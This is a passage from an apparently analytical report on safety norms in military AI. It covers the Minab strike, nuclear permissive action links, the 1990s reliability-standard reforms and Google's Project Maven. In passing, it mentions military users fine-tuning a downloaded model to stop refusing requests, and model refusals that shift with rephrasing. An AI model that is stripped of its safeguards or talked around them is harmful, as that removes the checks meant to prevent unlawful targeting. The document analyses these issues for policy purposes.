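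Military usefulness doesn't easily explain these cuts. A missile that hits a school when the commander meant to hit a military site has failed by the commander's own standard, so people who check targets are militarily useful. As with the cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office, leaders seem to have given up something that helps weapons work as intended. The case isn't conclusive, because some of the staff studied past harm or advised on how to respond to it, and nobody has shown that a fully staffed office would have caught the error in Minab.

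None of the model tests would have caught it either. A model could answer every question about the law of war correctly and still rank a school as a military target if the file listed it as one. According to the officials, most of the failures happened outside the model: old data, ignored warnings and too few people to check. The strike is therefore weak evidence about the safety of Claude or any other model, but much better evidence about what happens when an organization speeds up targeting while cutting the number of people who check targets.

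### What is missing on the Chinese side

There appears to be no comparable public account of Chinese AI in combat, mainly because the PLA has not fought a war in more than four decades. The nearest evidence is its purchase notices, research papers about simulated operations, and the article in its newspaper warning that a model might give commanders the answers they want to hear. These documents describe plans and worries, but none reports an accident.

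This silence doesn't show that Chinese systems are safe. The world learned about Minab because the missiles fell in another country, whose government had strong reason to publicize the deaths. American officials then talked to reporters, and members of Congress demanded answers. If a PLA drone picked out the wrong vehicle during an exercise in a closed training area, no foreign government would be there to report it, and a Chinese officer who described it to a journalist could face prosecution for revealing state secrets.

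It isn't evidence of hidden disasters either. The PLA may test its systems carefully, or it may not yet rely on them for anything important. The test results give some idea of what PLA units would get from a downloaded model, including refusals that depend on wording and advice that changes from one run to the next. They don't show how many people check a target before a Chinese commander approves it.

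## Historical cases: nuclear weapon locks, military standards and Project Maven

Commercial AI has been part of American weapons programs for less than a decade, too short a time to show whether a safety norm survives after its first supporters leave. Two older cases cover longer periods. In the 1960s, civilian engineers put locks on nuclear weapons, although the military chiefs saw little need for them. In the 1990s, the Pentagon replaced many of its own standards with commercial ones. A more recent case is Project Maven, a military AI project that Google left in 2018 under pressure from its employees. The company has since reversed its position on such work.

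### Locks on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at bases across Western Europe, some of them on aircraft and missiles that allied crews operated. American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons, which in practice could mean posting a few guards. President Kennedy wondered whether these arrangements "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. Officials also worried that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

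The idea of a lock was already a few years old. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) had proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. It also recommended more environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from going off until they detect the conditions of an authorized use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Iklé worked at RAND, a research organization funded largely by the Air Force.

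A permissive action link is a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks the electrical path that arms the warhead until someone enters the right code. A soldier who steals the weapon, or a pilot who decides to start a war, can't set off a nuclear explosion without the code. Later versions used longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The lock enforces human judgment over force only in a narrow sense, because it ensures that the person deciding has the authority to do so but not that the decision is a good one.

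Sandia, a laboratory that engineered nuclear weapons for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, built the electromechanical lock. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the European bases in late 1960 and came back alarmed. After reading their report, Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies, and Sandia urgently began developing the lock.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough given what the military needed from them. Sandia's engineers first called the device a "prescribed action link", but its supporters changed "prescribed" to "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive to officers.

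Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him a memorandum, *Permissive Action Links* (1962), that listed several options and estimated the cost and completion date of each. Kennedy chose one of the broader ones. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), an order of June 6 usually cited as NSAM 160, committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons that it had sent or would send to NATO commands. The order covered weapons for both American and allied forces, so Kennedy was not guarding only against foreigners.

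The order did not cover the bombers and long-range missiles based in the United States. Most of those belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that would strike the Soviet Union in a war. SAC's officers feared that a Soviet first strike would kill the people who held the codes or cut the lines used to send them, leaving crews with working weapons they could not use. SAC's bombs got locks years after the weapons in Europe did, and the Navy's missile submarines had no comparable locks throughout the Cold War.

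SAC is also accused of making one set of locks meaningless. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that SAC had set the unlocking code to eight zeros and kept it that way until 1977. By his account, crews had to confirm, as part of their checklist, that no other digit had been dialed in. Robert McNamara, who had pressed for the locks as Kennedy's defense secretary, was reportedly outraged when Blair told him. The Air Force denied the story in 2014, stating that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman missile.

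Neither side has published a document that settles the dispute. Blair was a direct witness and gave specific details, but he served at one base for a few years. The Air Force has the records, but it also has an interest in protecting its reputation. The lock was in the missile's launch equipment, not the warhead, so it wasn't strictly a permissive action link. If Blair was right, SAC installed the lock as ordered and then made it ineffective, much as a military unit might download a model and train it to stop refusing requests.

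The separation between the people who designed warheads and the people who would use them gave the President a choice. Sandia answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had its own budget and committee in Congress, so Sandia's engineers could work on a lock no general had asked for. Kennedy's order drew on extra money for the commission, so the armed services didn't have to give up any funds. Had the Air Force designed its own warheads, the Chiefs could have told Kennedy that a reliable lock was not technically possible, and few people outside the military would have known enough to disagree.

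The president could withhold the weapons, which gave him leverage over the Army and Air Force. They wanted the shipments to Europe to continue, so they had to accept the locks in exchange.

SAC is a fair guide to what would have happened without Kennedy's order. It served the same country and could have used the same technology, but no president required it to install locks in 1962, and it waited to do so. The European weapons would probably have received locks eventually, perhaps after a theft or an accident. Military usefulness alone doesn't explain the outcome, because the officers who judged usefulness valued readiness more than locks.

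### The turn to commercial standards

Thirty years after the nuclear locks brought a civilian idea into weapons, the Pentagon tried to adopt civilian practice wholesale. Until 1994, a program manager who wanted a radio or a truck would normally cite military standards, detailed documents specifying how the supplier should build and test it. Citing them was safer for the manager's career, since a manager who left one out would be blamed if something went wrong. But the standards raised costs and kept away companies that sold mainly to civilians.

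On June 29, 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry made managers justify using military standards, which had been the default. The Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994) required managers to describe the performance they wanted and leave the method to the supplier. If that was impractical, they were to use a nongovernment standard. They could use a military standard only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver". Perry wanted access to commercial technology and a larger industrial base in which the same factories served civilian and military customers. China's leaders later gave similar reasons for military-civil fusion.

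Perry also told the armed services to reduce direct oversight by relying on process controls and nongovernment standards in place of some testing and inspection during development and production. The services often went further than the memorandum required and banned military standards without checking whether a commercial equivalent existed.

The reform treated two safety-related standards differently. MIL-STD-785 covered reliability, or how long equipment works before it fails. MIL-STD-882 covers system safety, in which engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and reduce the risk. The Pentagon canceled the reliability standard on July 30, 1998, in a one-page notice. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Program for Systems and Equipment Development and Production* (1998) stated only that users could consult "various national and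 international documents" instead.

The safety standard survived the reform, though a joint team from government and industry rewrote it in a looser form to fit. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D* (2000) moved the lists of tasks and common approaches from earlier versions to a reference guide and no longer specified which safety reports a contractor must deliver. The standard remains in wide use. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, a 2025 engineering paper, says it is required for developing systems across all branches of the armed forces but gives little detail on how to reduce a given risk. A working group has been revising the standard again, and DeLuca's 2024 slides list the Pentagon's AI office among the bodies involved.

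No document explains why one standard was kept and the other wasn't. Commercial firms had plenty of experience with reliability, so officials could believe that a market substitute existed, whereas few civilian companies know how to keep a torpedo from exploding aboard a submarine.

### What happened to reliability

Reliability is a safety matter because a failed part can kill the crew or send a weapon off course. *Reliability growth* was the method that suffered most in the 1990s. Under this method, if the Army needs a radar that runs 200 hours between failures, engineers run an early version until something breaks, find the cause, redesign the part, and repeat this throughout development. The alternative is to test the radar once near the end, when a redesign is expensive and the schedule has no room for one.

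According to the Defense Science Board (2008), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, the armed services adopted the method after industry recommended it in the early 1970s, and wrote it into the 1980 version of MIL-STD-785. Programs that used it between 1980 and 1988 quadrupled the average time between failures. It helped to develop the Black Hawk helicopter and the Abrams tank. Most programs stopped using it in the mid-to-late 1990s, during a reform meant to bring in commercial practice. The main exception was Navy and Air Force aircraft.

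Several sets of figures show how often systems met their reliability requirements in operational tests.

| Who reports the figure | Systems counted | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon reliability guide, 2005 | "Some defense systems" | 41% (1985–1990) | 20% (1996–2000) |
| Pentagon test office, 2013 | Programs under its oversight | Nearly 64% (fiscal 1985–1996) | 56% (fiscal 1997–2013) |
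| National Research Council, 2015, using Defense Science Board data | Major Army systems | None given | About one-third (1997–2006) |

The fall from 41 to 20 percent is the most dramatic figure. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) presents it as covering the Pentagon's largest programs, but the Department of Defense's earlier *RAM Guide* (2005), which takes it from a 2001 briefing by Army evaluators, describes the sample only as "some defense systems". If the evaluators chose different kinds of systems for the two periods, the comparison could be badly misleading.

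DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, has a clearer sample and shows a much smaller decline. The office plotted how far each system exceeded or missed its requirement from 1985 to 2013. It found a slight, statistically insignificant downward trend, and similar middle values before, during and after the years when the Pentagon relied on commercial practice. It concluded that reliability had not improved, but did not find that the reform had made it much worse.

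### Did the reform cause the decline?

Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, told a National Research Council workshop that the problem became very serious in the mid-1990s. He said the reforms of that period eliminated sets of standards, ended the role of the Office of the Secretary of Defense in overseeing reliability and developmental testing, and came with severe staff cuts.

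The timing fits badly with the most quoted figures, however. Major systems take 10 to 15 years to develop, as the National Research Council points out, so a system that went through operational tests between 1996 and 2000 would have started development between about 1981 and 1990. The old standard was in force then, and the Pentagon did not cancel it until 1998. The reform could still have hurt such systems by ending reliability work partway through, but it can't have shaped their basic design.

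The reform's full effect should appear from around 2004. Some results from those years are poor. In fiscal 2004, DOT&E judged seven of 14 systems unsuitable for field use, compared with about 30 percent of all systems since 1983. Suitability covers more than reliability, but systems that fail it usually do so because they are unreliable. However, DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010) reports that 66 percent of the programs on its list that had finished initial operational tests met their reliability requirements, slightly more than before the reform. The rate varies a lot from year to year because there are so few systems each year.

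Aircraft offer a rough comparison group. Most Navy and Air Force aircraft programs kept reliability growth testing, but many of those still had high failure rates, so dropping the method can't be the whole explanation. The Defense Science Board blamed weak initial requirements, the loss of reliability offices and faults that testers reported but nobody fixed.

Staffing changes are a likelier cause. Congress ordered cuts to the Pentagon's acquisition workforce in each defense act from fiscal 1996 to 1999. The Army's developmental test command shrank by 45 percent during the 1990s, and the number of soldiers in it fell from 1,836 in 1991 to 61 in 2007. These soldiers had recent field experience and could tell an engineer, for example, that a hatch was impossible to open while wearing gloves. In the Air Force, contractors' share of the test workforce rose from about 20 to 50 percent between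 1994 and 2003, and some contracts gave the government no right to see a contractor's test data. Weapons were also becoming more complicated and using far more software.

The Defense Science Board concluded that the end of reliability growth "may not be a direct result" of the reform, and that inexperience and budget cuts would probably have caused many of the same problems anyway. The panel may have been reluctant to condemn a popular policy, but the figures support its caution. Companies also kept following many of the canceled standard's procedures voluntarily. The reform probably made matters worse, mainly by removing written guidance just as the people who knew the methods by heart were leaving. The evidence doesn't show that it caused a large fall by itself.

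The Pentagon then spent years bringing the method back. Industry, the military and academics wrote a replacement standard in 2008, and in 2009 Congress required major programs to have a reliability growth program. Bell, Avery and Wells studied the period that followed in *Reliability Survey of Military Acquisition Systems*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the Pentagon. The share of programs with a reliability growth strategy rose from 55 percent among those with test plans from before July 2008 to 92 percent among those with plans from 2012 and 2013, but results did not improve.

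Some programs had added a growth curve, a chart of expected progress, to the test plan only because the test office asked for one. Among the programs surveyed in 2013, 58 percent of those with a growth curve met their reliability requirement, compared with 64 percent of those without. The samples are too small for the difference to mean much, but the curves had no large benefit.

Actual performance at a checkpoint was a much better predictor of passing operational tests. Bell and colleagues counted 15 programs that set a reliability standard for entering those tests and met it, and 13 of them went on to pass. Another seven missed their entry standard, and all of them failed. The checkpoint didn't necessarily make systems more reliable, since better-designed systems would pass both tests. But the Pentagon could tell from the results which systems were not ready, and it tested them anyway.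 Failing the final test also had little consequence. Of 52 systems that the test office evaluated between 2006 and 2011, half missed their reliability threshold, and the Pentagon canceled none of them.

This history suggests that militaries don't reliably keep the norms that make weapons work. Reliability growth saved money and improved equipment by the military's own standard, yet most programs dropped it for about a decade. The cost fell on the manager trying to finish development on time, while the benefit came years later in someone else's maintenance budget. Hegseth's 2025 cut to the operational test office similarly saves money immediately, while any faults that testers miss will appear later.

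### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because it had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google joined later that year as a subcontractor to help build software that picks out vehicles, buildings and other objects. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for nonoffensive purposes. Leaked emails indicated that its managers hoped for much more business, perhaps $250 million a year.

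The contract became public in March 2018. By early April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. Several managers, particularly in the cloud business, wanted to keep the work, and some argued that the military would get better and safer software with Google's help than without it.

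On June 1 the head of Google's cloud division told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The employees had won a narrower use restriction than they had asked for.

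Google's restriction had very little effect on Maven. Google finished its contract, other companies took over the work, and Palantir became the main supplier of a system that US forces used for targeting in Iran in 2026. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon changed a test or a procedure in Maven to satisfy Google's employees. A company's refusal stops a program only if nobody else can do the work, and several firms could build software to identify vehicles in video.

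The protest probably had more effect indirectly. Pentagon leaders feared losing access to the best engineers and asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and academics, to propose ethical principles for AI. The board, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, consulted experts and the public for over a year and approved its proposal on October 31, 2019. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted a version of it in February 2020.

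Esper's version was slightly weaker than the board's. The board had asked the Pentagon to "avoid" unintended bias, while Esper's version said "minimize". The board had also wanted a way to shut down systems that showed unintended escalatory behavior, either by human action or automatically. Esper kept the ability to shut down a misbehaving system but left out escalation and the automatic option. Automatic shutdown might have been the most testable item in the document.

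The Pentagon might have written AI principles even if Google's employees had not protested. It had already published a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, and other governments were also drafting AI principles in 2018. The protest better explains the timing and the choice of author than why the principles were written at all. A panel of people from the technology industry was more likely than a committee of generals to reassure engineers in California.

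Google's pledge ended on February 4, 2025, when the company removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, said democracies should lead in developing AI and companies should work with governments that share their values, including on national security. That July Google signed its agreement with CDAO, and in April 2026 it went ahead with the classified contract despite its employees' letter.

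Fewer people signed the second letter than the first. By then, technology companies had been laying off staff and Google's rivals were already selling to the Pentagon. It is hard to say which of these changes mattered most. The pledge always depended on Google's managers, who could withdraw it whenever keeping it would hurt the company more than the employees' anger would. The Pentagon's own principles, which are much vaguer, are still officially in force. The norm lasted longer as a military rule than as company policy, partly because the military rule required little.

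### Which features recur, and where AI differs

In these cases, a safety norm had the most effect when somebody outside the weapons program could stop the program. Kennedy could hold back nuclear weapons from Europe until the locks were on the way. The test office could report that a radar was unreliable, but it couldn't prevent the Pentagon from buying the radar. Google's employees could stop only Google's work on Project Maven, and Anthropic could withhold only its own next model.

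Technical knowledge outside the program was just as important. Sandia's engineers could show that a lock worked, while the armed services lost many of the people who knew how to make equipment reliable, and a new standard couldn't replace them. University laboratories and the test office are the closest equivalents to Sandia for military AI, but neither builds the most capable models, whereas in 1962 the government's own laboratories built every American warhead.

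The largest weakness in the nuclear comparison is probably that militaries can buy AI models from another supplier or download them, so a lab that insists on a safeguard competes with labs that don't. Officers who disliked the locks on nuclear warheads could not get warheads elsewhere.

The locks also strengthened the government's authority by taking power away from a rogue pilot or an allied general and giving it to the President, who held the codes. A supplier's limit on autonomous weapons gives power to a company, which was Hegseth's main objection. An AI safeguard that resembled the nuclear lock would leave control with the military's civilian leaders, for instance by requiring a senior official's code before a targeting system could select targets on its own. Trump's June 2026 order would permit that, since no company could use the lock to shut the system off.

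Even then, the safeguard would be harder to build than a nuclear lock, which only checks whether a code is correct. A model that must refuse unlawful attacks has to interpret the scene and infer the user's intent, and its answer may change if the user rephrases the request. It is also harder to test, because testers can try every part of a lock but can't reproduce every battlefield situation the model might face.

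The reliability figures need a similar adjustment. A radar's design stays much the same for years, so its time between failures in testing is a fair guide to its later performance. An AI model may fail without any part breaking, because the seabed, the season or the enemy's camouflage has changed, and a new version may arrive within months. One advantage of short development cycles is that if the Pentagon cuts testing too far, it won't have to wait 10 or 15 years to see the results. But the faults will show up early only if someone is still looking for them. Otherwise, the first reports may come from the field.

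The comparison is weakest for China. Sandia was independent of the Air Force, Congress had a committee that could inspect bases, and Google's employees could publish their letter. China's state-owned arms makers and its military both answer to the Communist Party's leaders. Those leaders could order locks on weapons, as Kennedy did, but they would have fewer outsiders to tell them that the locks were needed.
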